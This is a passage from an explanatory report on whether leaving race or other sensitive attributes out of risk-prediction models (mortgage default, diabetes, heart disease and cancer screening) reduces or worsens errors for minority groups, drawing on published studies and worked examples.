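The same split holds for flexible models if the difference in risk between groups is the same at every x and R² comes from an equally flexible prediction of the attribute. If the difference varies with x, no single R² can describe how much of it comes back, and the general rule has to be applied at each x.

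Flexibility also changes predictions for a reason unrelated to guessing anyone's group. Suppose that borrowers with very low or very high incomes default more often, whatever their group. A flexible model will fit this curve and raise the predicted risk at both extremes. Blue borrowers will be worse off on average because more of them have extreme incomes. The change in their predictions would look the same as if the model had guessed their group, although group membership adds nothing to the prediction once income is known.

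### Triangulation in US mortgages

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these two explanations in *Predictably Unequal?*. They called a model's recovery of race from combinations of permitted inputs *triangulation*. Their data linked lenders' records of race to the later performance of 9.4 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They counted a borrower as defaulting if payments fell at least 90 days behind within three years.

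The economists compared logistic regression with a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs included income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, but not race. They trained the models on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The random forest was more accurate, but some groups benefited more than others. In an earlier summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the economists reported that it predicted a lower risk than logistic regression did for about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers and about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

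To find out why, they started from a logistic regression without race and improved it in two steps, by adding race and by switching to a random forest. When they added race first, it accounted for only 2% of the total improvement in the share of variation in defaults explained, and the switch to a random forest accounted for the other 98%. Race should have accounted for most of the improvement in that order if the random forest's main advantage came from working out people's race. When they switched to a random forest first and added race afterwards, race accounted for 12%.

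The slides also include a version that lets race interact with the other inputs. In that version, race and its interactions account for about 8% of the improvement in explained variation but 31% of the improvement in precision, the share of predicted defaults that happen. Flexibility still accounts for most of the improvement on every measure.

The same slides show how well the permitted inputs predict whether a borrower is Black or Hispanic. The R² was 0.061 with logistic regression and 0.081 with the random forest. By the earlier formula, if race made the same difference to every borrower's risk, only 6% to 8% of that difference would reappear as a gap in predictions. The random forest predicts race better, but neither model predicts it well, which is consistent with the small role of triangulation.

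This decomposition divides up only the improvement in *overall* accuracy, and Black and Hispanic borrowers seem to make up only about 7% of the sample, judging from the reported errors. An attribute can add little to overall accuracy and still matter a great deal to a small group, as in the example of the second court. The study is good evidence that random forests did not become more accurate mainly by inferring race, but weaker evidence that omitting race causes only small errors for minority borrowers.

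Fuster and colleagues also simulated a competitive lending market, in which switching to a random forest raised the share of Black borrowers who could get a loan from 77.7% to 79.3%. But the average interest rate for Black borrowers rose from 0.02 percentage points above the market average to 0.06, and rates varied more within every group. The published version, *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), also attributes the wider disparities in rates mainly to flexibility. These findings depend on the inputs lenders had in those years, and richer data could produce a much higher R².

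### How well other data reveal race and sex

Some inputs reveal a person's group so well that auditors use them to infer it. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), for example, an online loan platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. Language models can make similar inferences without being trained on loan data. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked language models to set interest rates and replaced any direct mention of race with the university the applicant had attended, but large differences in rates remained. The association comes from the models' training text, so removing race from the application form doesn't remove the association.

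Medical data can reveal race in less obvious ways. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation to predict the recorded race of intensive-care patients. The study matched 844 Black patients with 844 white patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Its best model had an *AUC* of 0.74. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one group than to a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

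Oxygen saturation was the most informative input, probably because of how hospitals measure it. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, and skin color can affect its readings. The researchers' model reached an AUC of 0.72 using pulse oximeter readings along with heart and breathing rates, but 0.60 when oxygen was measured through an arterial line instead.

The study's comparison of logistic regression with flexible methods may exaggerate the benefit of flexibility. Logistic regression scored only 0.61 on the full set of vital signs, but 0.73 when the researchers removed the blood pressure readings. The lower score may have come from using too many inputs for so few patients.

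Medical images can reveal far more about race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images, which radiologists had generally assumed was nearly impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers looked for a simple explanation but found none. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The networks still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

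Later work has found the same kind of information in models that were not trained to detect it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a general-purpose chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images, and found that the model's internal representation predicted sex, age and race better than the radiologists did. Differences in illness don't seem to explain all of this, because *SHORTKIT-ML*, which applied 13 detection methods to such representations, found some signal even among patients with the same diagnosis. The methods agreed only moderately, though. After the researchers set aside three that always reported a signal, about a third of the rest detected race in one of the main data sets.

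Results from heart ultrasound are more mixed. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a model on videos from Stanford and tested it at a hospital in Los Angeles. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. They also trained models on deliberately unbalanced samples, for instance with mostly men among the white patients and mostly women among the others. As the imbalance increased, the AUC for race rose to about 0.85, because the models could identify sex and use it as a proxy for race.

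A proxy effect works the same way whether a model detects race "itself" or something correlated with it, and either can raise R². But a signal that depends on which patients a hospital treats may disappear or reverse at another hospital. R² measured in the training data is then a poor guide to how much of the direct effect will return elsewhere.

An AUC also can't be read as the share of the direct effect that returns, because R², unlike AUC, depends on group size. In the mortgage data, an AUC of 0.75 went with an R² of 0.06 to 0.08. Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in two groups, and the AUC is 0.95. A straight-line prediction of group from the score would have an R² of about 0.57 if the groups were equally large, but about 0.26 if one group made up 7% of the population.

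Little of the group difference may come back even when R² is high, because the amount that returns is b2·R² and b2 may be close to zero. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this on 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. For each of 24 characteristics, they measured how well a simple classifier could recover the characteristic from a model's representation of an X-ray. They then removed the part of the representation that was linearly related to that characteristic, retrained the disease classifiers, and measured how far the AUC for detecting disease and other findings fell.

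| Characteristic | AUC for recovering it | Fall in AUC for findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifiers relied very little on sex or race, even though both were easier to recover than heart failure. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding in question mattered more than how easily it could be recovered, and explained about half of the variation in these falls.

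The removal was incomplete, since a neural network could still recover race from the altered representation with an AUC of 0.91. A further test on five of the characteristics also removed nonlinear information and put them in the same order. AUC is also a limited measure here because it depends only on how a model ranks patients, not on its calibration by group.

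## What happens when age and body mass index are used without race to predict diabetes?

Diabetes screening is a good test of the formulas because researchers can compare a blind model's predictions with laboratory results from people whose race is recorded. About 1 in 10 Americans have type 2 diabetes, which can damage the heart, kidneys and eyes. Early detection helps, but screening takes patients' time and money, so doctors aim it at people with at least a moderate risk. Coots and colleagues found that leaving race and ethnicity out of the predictions caused large errors but changed few decisions about whom to screen.

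### Errors by group

The data came from NHANES (the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey), a US government survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. The researchers took the four rounds from 2011 to 2018 and kept about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70 who were not pregnant and had a BMI between 18.5 and 50. Their blind model predicts diabetes from age and BMI alone, and their aware model adds race and ethnicity.

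About 1% of the people given a 1% risk by the blind model had diabetes, so the model was right on average. But among Asian patients with that score, the rate was about 2%. Among White patients with a predicted risk of 2%, the rate was just under 1.5%. The blind model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic patients. The aware model's predictions largely matched actual rates in every group.

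In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used the same survey to compare two hypothetical patients. For an Asian person aged 30 with a BMI of 21.5, the blind model predicts a risk of 1.15%, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2%. For a white person aged 40 with a BMI of 20.5, it predicts 1.9%, but the actual risk is 1.3%. With a screening threshold of 1.5%, the blind model would therefore fail to screen the Asian patient, whose actual risk is above the threshold, and would screen the white patient, whose actual risk is below it.

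The errors are proportionally larger for Asian patients than for white patients, as expected for a much smaller group.

The errors by group persisted when Coots and colleagues trained another blind model with ten extra inputs: gender, height, weight, highest past weight, waist circumference, diabetes in close family members, depression, income, health insurance and food security. Extra inputs can shrink such errors by helping to explain why the groups differ, which reduces the direct effect, or by helping to predict race, which raises the R² of the attribute. These inputs evidently did too little of either to eliminate the errors.

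A better measure of body shape might still help. Quyen Ngo-Metzger, a former scientific director of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care, said in Scientific American's *Diabetes Screening Standards in the U.S. Miss the Disease in Many People* that many studies favor waist-to-hip ratio over BMI. The extended model included waist size but no hip measurement.

### Matching thresholds across groups

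The task force recommends screening from age 35 for people with a BMI of 25 or more. In *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022) estimated the BMI at which 35-year-olds in other racial and ethnic groups have the same diabetes risk as a white 35-year-old with a BMI of 25. They fitted a logistic regression to data from 19,335 adults from the same survey years. The American College of Physicians' summary, *Tailoring diabetes screening by race, ethnicity may lead to earlier diagnosis* (2022), also lists equivalent starting ages for people with a BMI of 25 or more.

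| Group | Have diabetes at age 35 and BMI 25 | BMI with equivalent risk | Equivalent starting age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.4% | 25 | 35 |
| Hispanic | 3.0% | 18.5 | 25 |
| Black | 3.5% | Below 18.5 | 21 |
| Asian | 3.8% | 20 | 23 |

These thresholds express the direct effect of race in units of BMI and age. For a 35-year-old, being Asian is associated with as much extra diabetes risk as having a BMI about five units higher. The estimates are imprecise. The range for Asian adults runs from below 18.5 to 23, and the ranges for Black and Hispanic adults are at least as wide.

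Differences in body fat may explain part of the pattern. Fryar, Afful and Saif (2026), in *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults*, cite research suggesting that health risks begin at a lower BMI among Asian people. But they cite evidence that BMI overstates body fat among Black people. If so, Black adults have less fat than others at the same BMI and still have more diabetes, so something else must account for their higher risk. Ngo-Metzger mentions chronic stress, including stress from racism.

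The gap may be even wider for undiagnosed diabetes, and screening benefits only people who don't yet know they have the disease. According to ACP, 12.5% of cases among white Americans were undiagnosed, compared with 27.6% among Asian Americans and 22.8% among Black Americans. If those shares held at age 35 and a BMI of 25, about 0.2% of white adults and 1.0% of Asian adults would have undiagnosed diabetes. Before rounding, that is a sixfold difference, compared with less than threefold for all diabetes.

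Even a model that includes race misses differences within its racial categories. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* covers about 90,000 Chinese, Filipino and South Asian members of a health plan in Northern California. Diabetes was more common among Asian than white members in every weight category, and it was most common among Filipino and South Asian members. A model with a single "Asian" category will therefore tend to underestimate risk for Filipino and South Asian patients and overestimate it for Chinese patients. Aggarwal and colleagues could not examine these differences because their samples were too small.

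### The weights on body mass index and age

Leaving out race shifts the weight on BMI by the direct effect of race multiplied by the slope for predicting race from BMI, according to the omitted-variable formula. Across the four survey rounds, average BMI was about 25 for Asian adults, 29 for white adults, 30 for Hispanic adults and 31 for Black adults. In the newest data, from August 2021 to August 2023, Fryar and colleagues report obesity rates of 13% for Asian, 39% for white, 44% for Hispanic and 52% for Black adults.

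Asian adults have a lower average BMI than white adults but are more likely to have diabetes at the same BMI. Leaving race out should therefore shrink the model's coefficient on BMI. An invented example shows how little this improves predictions for Asian adults. In a population of white and Asian adults, 8% are Asian (close to the US ratio), and their BMI is 4 units lower on average than that of white adults. Each unit of BMI adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, and being Asian adds 4 points. Asian adults' real risk is therefore 2 points higher on average than white adults', because 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.

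If BMI has a standard deviation of 6.5, dropping race lowers BMI's coefficient from 0.50 to about 0.47. The model without race predicts that average risk is 1.9 points lower for Asian adults than for white adults, when it is actually higher. Its predictions are 3.6 points too low for Asian adults and 0.3 points too high for white adults. BMI is such a weak predictor of who is Asian (R² is about 0.03) that nearly all of race's direct effect becomes prediction error. The smaller coefficient also understates how much a higher BMI raises risk among people of the same race.

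For Black and Hispanic adults the slope is positive, because they have a higher average BMI than white adults and a higher risk of diabetes at the same BMI. Leaving race out therefore pushes the coefficient on BMI up for these groups' part of the bias. To compare the pushes roughly, we can multiply each group's share of adults by its distance from the overall average BMI and by its extra risk at age 35 and a BMI of 25. The last column scales the results so that the push from Asian adults is −10.

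| Group | Share of US adults | Average BMI | Extra risk compared with white adults | Relative push on the BMI weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6% | 25.1 | 2.4 points | −10 |
| Black | 11% | 30.9 | 2.1 points | +7 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 30.1 | 1.6 points | +4 |

The opposing effects on the BMI weight nearly cancel. The calculation ignores age and treats the extra risk as constant, so it can't show whether the weight rises or falls overall, but the change is probably small. A developer who retrained the model without race might see almost the same weight on BMI and conclude that nothing had changed, even though predictions for Asian patients were now far too low.

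Differences between racial groups are more likely to bias the weight on age in a single direction. In *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*, a study of 1.5 million adults in England, the average age was 46 for white people, 37 for South Asian people and 38 for Black people. Minority groups in the United States are also younger on average than the white population. Older people are therefore more likely to be white, and being white is associated with lower risk, so leaving out race should shrink the weight on age. The blind model would then understate how steeply diabetes risk rises with age within any one group.

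### Why few recommendations change

Coots and colleagues then asked what the errors cost patients. They set the cost of screening one person at 1 and the benefit of detecting a case of diabetes at r. For someone whose risk is p, the expected gain from screening is

p·r − 1

which is positive when p is greater than 1/r, the cost divided by the benefit. They chose r = 70, which gives a threshold of 1.43%, or roughly 1.5%. A patient at exactly the threshold has nothing to gain or lose on average, so the researchers call it the "point of indifference".

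If screening costs $100 in money, time and trouble, detecting a case is worth $7,000. The Asian patient with a risk of about 2% would lose an expected $40 by not being screened. The white patient with a risk of 1.3% would lose an expected $9 by being screened. Both losses are small because both patients are close to the threshold.

Most patients lose nothing at all, since the two models give them the same advice:

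| Group | Same recommendation from both models | Average gain per person from using the aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | About $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | About $0.04 |

The average gain over the whole population is about $1.50 per person. White patients gain because fewer of them go through unnecessary screening. The blind model underestimates risk for Black and Hispanic patients too, but this has little effect on their results because most people are well above the low screening threshold of 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimate that 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients are above it. Someone whose risk is estimated at 5% instead of 8% still gets screened, even though the error is large.

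An average over everyone also doesn't show how concentrated the gains are. Dividing $7.77 by the 16% of Asian patients whose advice changes gives about $49 for each of them. If all of them move from no screening to screening, their average risk must be about 2.1%, so the blind model would leave about 3 people with diabetes unscreened per 1,000 Asian adults. Whether that is a small loss is partly a matter of judgment. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that the total across the population is considerably larger than the per-person figures suggest.

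Their conclusion held across a wide range of values for r. A stronger objection is that r may differ between groups. Dhruv Kazi, the senior author of the Aggarwal study, told Scientific American that Black people with diabetes are more than twice as likely as white people with the disease to end up on dialysis. If early detection could prevent much of that dialysis, finding a case would be worth more for a Black patient, and the right threshold would be lower. Coots and colleagues assumed equal benefits and said that race would probably be more useful without that assumption.

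### Heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to three more diseases. They started from aware models that doctors already used, including the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart disease. They derived blind predictions by averaging each aware model's predictions over race, rather than training new blind models.

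The table measures benefit in units equal to the value of correctly treating or screening one person, with the costs of unnecessary interventions subtracted.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT scan |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| Same decision with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
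| Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

On this scale, the diabetes gain of $1.50 per person is about 2.1 per 10,000, similar to the gain for heart disease. Using race increases the model's benefit by roughly 0.5% for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. The groups with the worst errors gain most: Black patients for heart disease, Asian patients for breast cancer and Hispanic patients for lung cancer. No group gains more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases.

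These results are weaker evidence of how wrong blind models are than the diabetes study is. Coots and colleagues assumed the aware models were accurate and compared the blind predictions with theirs, not with who fell ill. For heart disease, the aware model has equations only for Black and white patients, and doctors use the white version for everyone else. The analysis therefore cannot detect any difference in heart risk between white, Asian and Hispanic patients that the other inputs don't capture.

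The survey did not record how many of each participant's close relatives had had breast cancer, so the researchers drew that number at random, using rates for each race. The lung cancer data came from a screening trial whose participants were about 90% white, and the researchers reweighted them to match the population by age, gender and race.

A race-blind model trained from scratch, with extra inputs correlated with race, might also make smaller errors than one produced by averaging. PREVENT, which predicts heart disease, is such a model. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* reports that PREVENT's predictions for heart attack and stroke were close to observed rates for Asian and Hispanic people overall, but 34% too high for Chinese participants.

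Other assumptions could make race look less useful than it is. For example, the framework uses one threshold per disease, but an error is more likely to change someone's treatment under a guideline with several cut-offs, like the new US one for cholesterol. But adding race could make predictions worse if a recorded difference between groups reflects how doctors diagnose a disease and not how common it is. The researchers give this label bias as a reason not to apply their results automatically.

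### Where the losses are larger

The reassuring results depend on setting the threshold at the level of risk where screening and not screening are equally good for the patient. When a service is scarce, capacity determines the threshold instead, and people just below it may have a great deal to gain from the service. Coots and colleagues considered a hypothetical budget that allowed diabetes screening for only the riskiest half of Americans, which would raise the threshold to about 6%. The benefit of using race would then grow about tenfold for minority patients.

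This follows from the screening formula. When screening is unlimited, a mistake near the cut-off costs almost nothing. When limited capacity raises the cut-off to 6%, a patient just below it who isn't screened loses an expected 70 × 0.06 − 1 = 3.2 times the cost of screening, or $320. Giving the last available test to someone with a 4% risk instead of someone with an 8% risk loses 70 × (0.08 − 0.04) = 2.8 times that cost, or $280.

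The 2025 framework has a similar example for heart disease. If statins were limited to people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of those eligible, using race would increase the benefit to Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 per 10,000 under the model without race. Under rationing, one patient's gain is another's loss, and in this example lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and white patients would get lower priority.

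Losses can also be substantial without rationing. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) used data on 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a British research database, to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years (*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*). Anyone with a predicted risk above 15% would join a diet and exercise program, which the researchers assumed would prevent 58% of cases. Like the American model, their model without race underestimated risk for Asian and Black participants.

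For Asian participants, the program guided by an aware model had a benefit equivalent to preventing 55 cases of diabetes per 10,000 people, after subtracting the burden of unnecessary referrals. Leaving out ethnicity reduced that benefit by 32 cases per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 49), which is more than half of it, though a small share of everyone in the group. The reduction is probably this large partly because the threshold is high. In the American example, most people whose risk the model underestimates are still above the 1.5% threshold, whereas a similar error near 15% can keep someone out of the program. UK Biobank is also 94% white, which pulls the blind model's predictions close to the white rate.

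Removing race can change decisions substantially in cancer prediction too. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, removing it cut the share of Black women with advanced cancer whom the model flagged from 75% to 48%.

### Current screening guidance

In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) lowered the starting age for diabetes screening from 40 to 35. USPSTF's *Screening for Prediabetes and Type 2 Diabetes* (2022) covers adults up to 70 who are overweight or obese and have no symptoms. The cut-offs are the same for everyone, but *Screening for Prediabetes and Diabetes* (2023) notes that the task force suggested doctors consider earlier screening in racial and ethnic groups with high risk at younger ages or lower BMI.

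This guideline is much cruder than the blind model that Coots and colleagues studied, so their finding does not show that the guideline works well. It excludes people of normal weight, many of whom have diabetes. ACP reports that among normal-weight adults aged 35 to 70, the rate is 3.5% for white Americans, 10.0% for Black Americans and 13.0% for Asian Americans. These rates are all well above 1.5%, so a blind risk score with that threshold would screen many of the people the guideline excludes, whatever their race. Replacing the BMI cut-off with a score could therefore matter more than adding race to the score.

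An editorial published with Aggarwal and colleagues' study urged the task force to reflect differences in risk between racial and ethnic groups, as it already does with risk factors for other conditions. Michael Barry, a vice chair of the task force, replied in Scientific American that the task force would need more evidence that new cut-offs lead to better long-term outcomes. The study could not provide that evidence because it only recorded who had diabetes at one point in time. Kazi worried that, unless the guideline changes, insurers may refuse to pay for tests for people younger than 35 or with a BMI below 25.

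Some screening advice uses a lower BMI cut-off of 23 for Asian adults. *Clinical performance and health equity implications* tested the American Diabetes Association's 2023 criteria with that cut-off. Among men with diabetes or prediabetes, the criteria selected a smaller share of Black and white men for screening than of men in other groups. Among men without either condition, they selected the largest share in the Asian group. Changing one group's cut-off can therefore bring the risk at that cut-off closer to other groups' while leaving sensitivity and specificity unequal.

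## When does removing the attribute make predictions worse for a group?

Leaving out a sensitive attribute makes predictions less accurate for a group in three main situations, and more than one can apply to the same model:

- The group's risk differs from that of other people with the same inputs, the records of who had the outcome are correct, and the other inputs predict the attribute poorly.
- One of the inputs is less reliable for the group than for other people.
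- An input has a different relationship with the outcome in the group, and developers have enough data to learn the difference.

### Unequal risk at equal inputs

In the first situation, leaving out the attribute does the most harm when its direct effect is large, the other variables predict it poorly (a low R²) and the group is small, as the formula for a group's average error implies. Diabetes risk among Asian Americans is an example. The records have to be correct, because a model that uses the attribute would also learn any difference between groups in how often doctors diagnose the illness.

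Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, retrained a model that helps doctors choose which current and former smokers to screen with CT scans. The model estimates how many days of life a person would gain from three yearly scans, and anyone who would gain at least 16.2 days is eligible. One part predicts death from lung cancer and another predicts death from any cause. Among people with the same age, smoking history and other inputs, the rate of lung cancer death was 48% higher for Black people, and about a third lower for Hispanic and Asian people, than for white people.

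For each version of the model, the table shows predicted deaths divided by actual deaths. A ratio below 1 means the model underestimated the risk.

| Group | Lung cancer deaths, with race | Lung cancer deaths, without race | All deaths, with race | All deaths, without race | Change in number eligible without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.03 | 0.72 | 1.03 | 0.90 | −39% |
| Hispanic | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 1.08 | +108% |
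| Asian | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 1.14 | +73% |
| White | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Almost none |

Predictions for white people barely changed because they made up 86% of the people used to train the lung cancer part of the model and 64% of those used to train the other part. Predictions for minority groups changed in different directions because some groups had a higher risk than white people and others had a lower one.

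The other inputs made up for very little of the missing information. Treating every Black smoker as white would have lowered their predicted lung cancer deaths by 32% (1 − 1/1.48), and retraining without race lowered them by 30%. The weights on the other inputs hardly changed. For example, the estimated rate of lung cancer death among people who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 50 years or more went from 2.45 to 2.42 times the rate among the lightest smokers.

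Nationally, about 414,000 Black smokers would lose eligibility for screening, while about 234,000 Hispanic and 68,000 Asian smokers would gain it. Screening would have added an average of 18.5 days of life for the Black smokers who lose eligibility, compared with about 14 days for the people replacing them. These estimates assume that the model with race is right for everyone. That is hard to check for Asian and Hispanic people because the test data included only 4 lung cancer deaths among Asian people and 31 among Hispanic people.

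A less accurate model can also give a group more access to care. When Landy and colleagues removed race only from the part of the model that predicts death from any cause, the model overestimated how long Black smokers would live and therefore how much life they could gain from a scan. The number of people eligible for a scan rose by 13% among Black smokers but fell by 26% among Asian smokers and 14% among Hispanic smokers.

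The researchers preferred to keep race and calculate each minority patient's benefit twice, once with the patient's own life expectancy and once with that of a similar white person. The higher figure determines eligibility. This also raised Black eligibility by 13%, but nobody became ineligible. They reasoned that a short life expectancy caused partly by poor access to care should not be a reason to deny someone more care. The online version of the calculator now uses this method.

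*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, which covers 3.3 million mammograms, shows the same pattern of errors in a much larger data set. Among women screened every year, the model without race predicted 39% too few advanced cancers for Black women, 28% too many for Asian women and 8% too many for white women. With race included, the ratio of predicted to observed cancers was 1.00 in every group. This probably overstates the accuracy of the model with race, because a logistic regression that includes race almost automatically matches each group's total in its own training data. But the 39% shortfall is too large to dismiss for that reason.

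Removing race barely changed the overall AUC, which fell from 0.682 to 0.677. Among Black women, AUC rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.656. Because AUC depends only on ranking, a developer who checked nothing else would have missed the shortfall. Overestimating risk may help some patients. Without race, the model flagged 17% of the Asian women who had advanced cancer, up from 6%, though it also flagged more healthy Asian women.

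### Four ways of handling race in one model

Doctors must decide how closely to monitor patients for recurrence after colorectal cancer surgery. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,230 patients of a Southern California health system. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

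The researchers tried four approaches: a model without race, a model that included race and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer, a model that let race interact with every input, and a separate model for each group. They tested each model on patients it had not been trained on. The table gives the *false-negative rate*, the share of patients with a recurrence who had a predicted risk below 5%.

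| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian and Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race left out | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Race added | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Race interacts with every input | 8.1% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| Separate models | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |

Without race, the model missed recurrences three to four times as often in Hispanic and Asian patients as in white patients. Adding race lowered the miss rate in all three minority groups and raised it for white patients, so the overall rate stayed at about 7%. But the false-alarm rate, the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model flagged, rose from 64% to 82% for Asian patients, while it fell from 69% to 64% for white patients.

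Adding race improved calibration most for Black patients. Khor and colleagues measured calibration with a *calibration slope*, which is 1 when actual risk rises at the same rate as predicted risk. The model without race had a slope of 1.00 overall but 1.51 for Black patients, meaning that it overestimated risk for the lowest-risk Black patients and underestimated it for the highest-risk ones. Adding race brought the slope for Black patients to 1.09.

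Adding race made other measures worse for Black patients. Their AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and their *net benefit*, a score that counts correct flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms, also fell. The difference in their false-negative rate, 8.3% against 7.0%, amounts to about one patient, since only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence within three years. The evidence that leaving out race did harm is therefore stronger for Hispanic and Asian patients, whose net benefit rose when the researchers added race, though these groups were small too.

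### When a "no" means different things

A blind model can also go wrong when two groups have the same risk but one group's records are less accurate. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups have a parent or sibling who had a certain cancer. These people have a 10% risk of getting it, and everyone else has a 2% risk. Doctors record the family history of everyone in group A, but of only half the people with an affected relative in group B. The other 100 have a "no" in their files because nobody asked or they did not know.

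| Group | Family history in the file | People | Get cancer | Actual risk | Blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 200 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| A | No | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| B | Yes | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| B | No | 900 | 26 | 2.9% | 2.5% |

In each group, 36 people get cancer. But a "no" is less reassuring in group B, because 100 of the 900 people with that answer have an affected relative. The blind model gives everyone with a "no" the same 2.5% risk. If a clinic used it to screen people with a predicted risk above 2.7%, it would miss 26 of the 36 cancers in group B and 16 of the 36 in group A. With an aware model, the clinic would screen everyone in group B. Group membership improves the prediction here only because it indicates how reliable the recorded family history is.

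Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, looked for this effect in a study of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were slightly more likely than white participants to develop colorectal cancer within ten years (1.5% versus 1.3%). But fewer Black participants reported a family history of the disease (5.9% versus 8.4%), and more said they did not know their family history (7.2% versus 4.4%).

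The researchers compared a race-blind model with one that included race and let the weight on family history differ by race. Both used age, sex, past screening and habits such as smoking. The table shows each model's predicted odds of cancer, relative to the odds for a white person with no reported family history and otherwise the same inputs.

| | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
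| White, reported history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

A reported family history raised the odds by 80% for white participants but made almost no difference for Black participants. The race-blind model's single odds ratio of 1.26 fits neither group. That model also underestimated risk for Black participants overall and overestimated it for white participants.

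Adding race to the model raised AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. But in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66% to 74%. Roughly 72% of the people who developed cancer were Black, so the model without race had put too few Black participants in the high-risk half.

Zink and colleagues attribute the weak signal from family history largely to underreporting, but underreporting alone can't explain a result this extreme. Suppose that 10% of Black participants had an affected relative, that only 5.9% reported one, and that a true family history raised the odds by 74%, as the researchers found for white participants before adjusting for habits and screening. A reported history would still raise the odds by about 70%, because the few missed histories would be mixed in with many correct "no" answers.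 Instead, Black participants who reported a history had 2% lower odds, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was only a 29% increase. Some of the "yes" answers may also have been wrong, perhaps because people misremembered which cancer a relative had, though the result held when the researchers coded the answers in other ways.

Family history also cannot explain most of the change in who counts as high-risk, because over 90% of participants did not report one. The change comes mainly from the 38% higher odds for Black participants without a reported history, which the researchers attribute to several causes, including unequal access to care and screening. The study is good evidence that an input can be less informative for one group, but much of the benefit of adding race came from a difference in risk between groups with the same inputs.

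Other inputs can be unreliable in similar ways. Zink and colleagues note that medical records can omit illnesses in people who have trouble getting care. Smoking histories may be misleading even when they are correct. Landy and colleagues cite research in which Black smokers took in 30% more nicotine from each cigarette than white smokers did, so a pack a day may mean more exposure for a Black smoker.

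Missing data do not always make a model underestimate risk, though. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), laboratory results were available within three hours for 79% of Black patients' emergency visits and 85% of white patients'. But among visits that ended in the outcome the model was predicting, the shares were 97% for Black patients and 96% for white patients. Nearly all of the gap was among patients who did not have the outcome, so it gives little reason to think the model missed sick Black patients more often than sick white patients.

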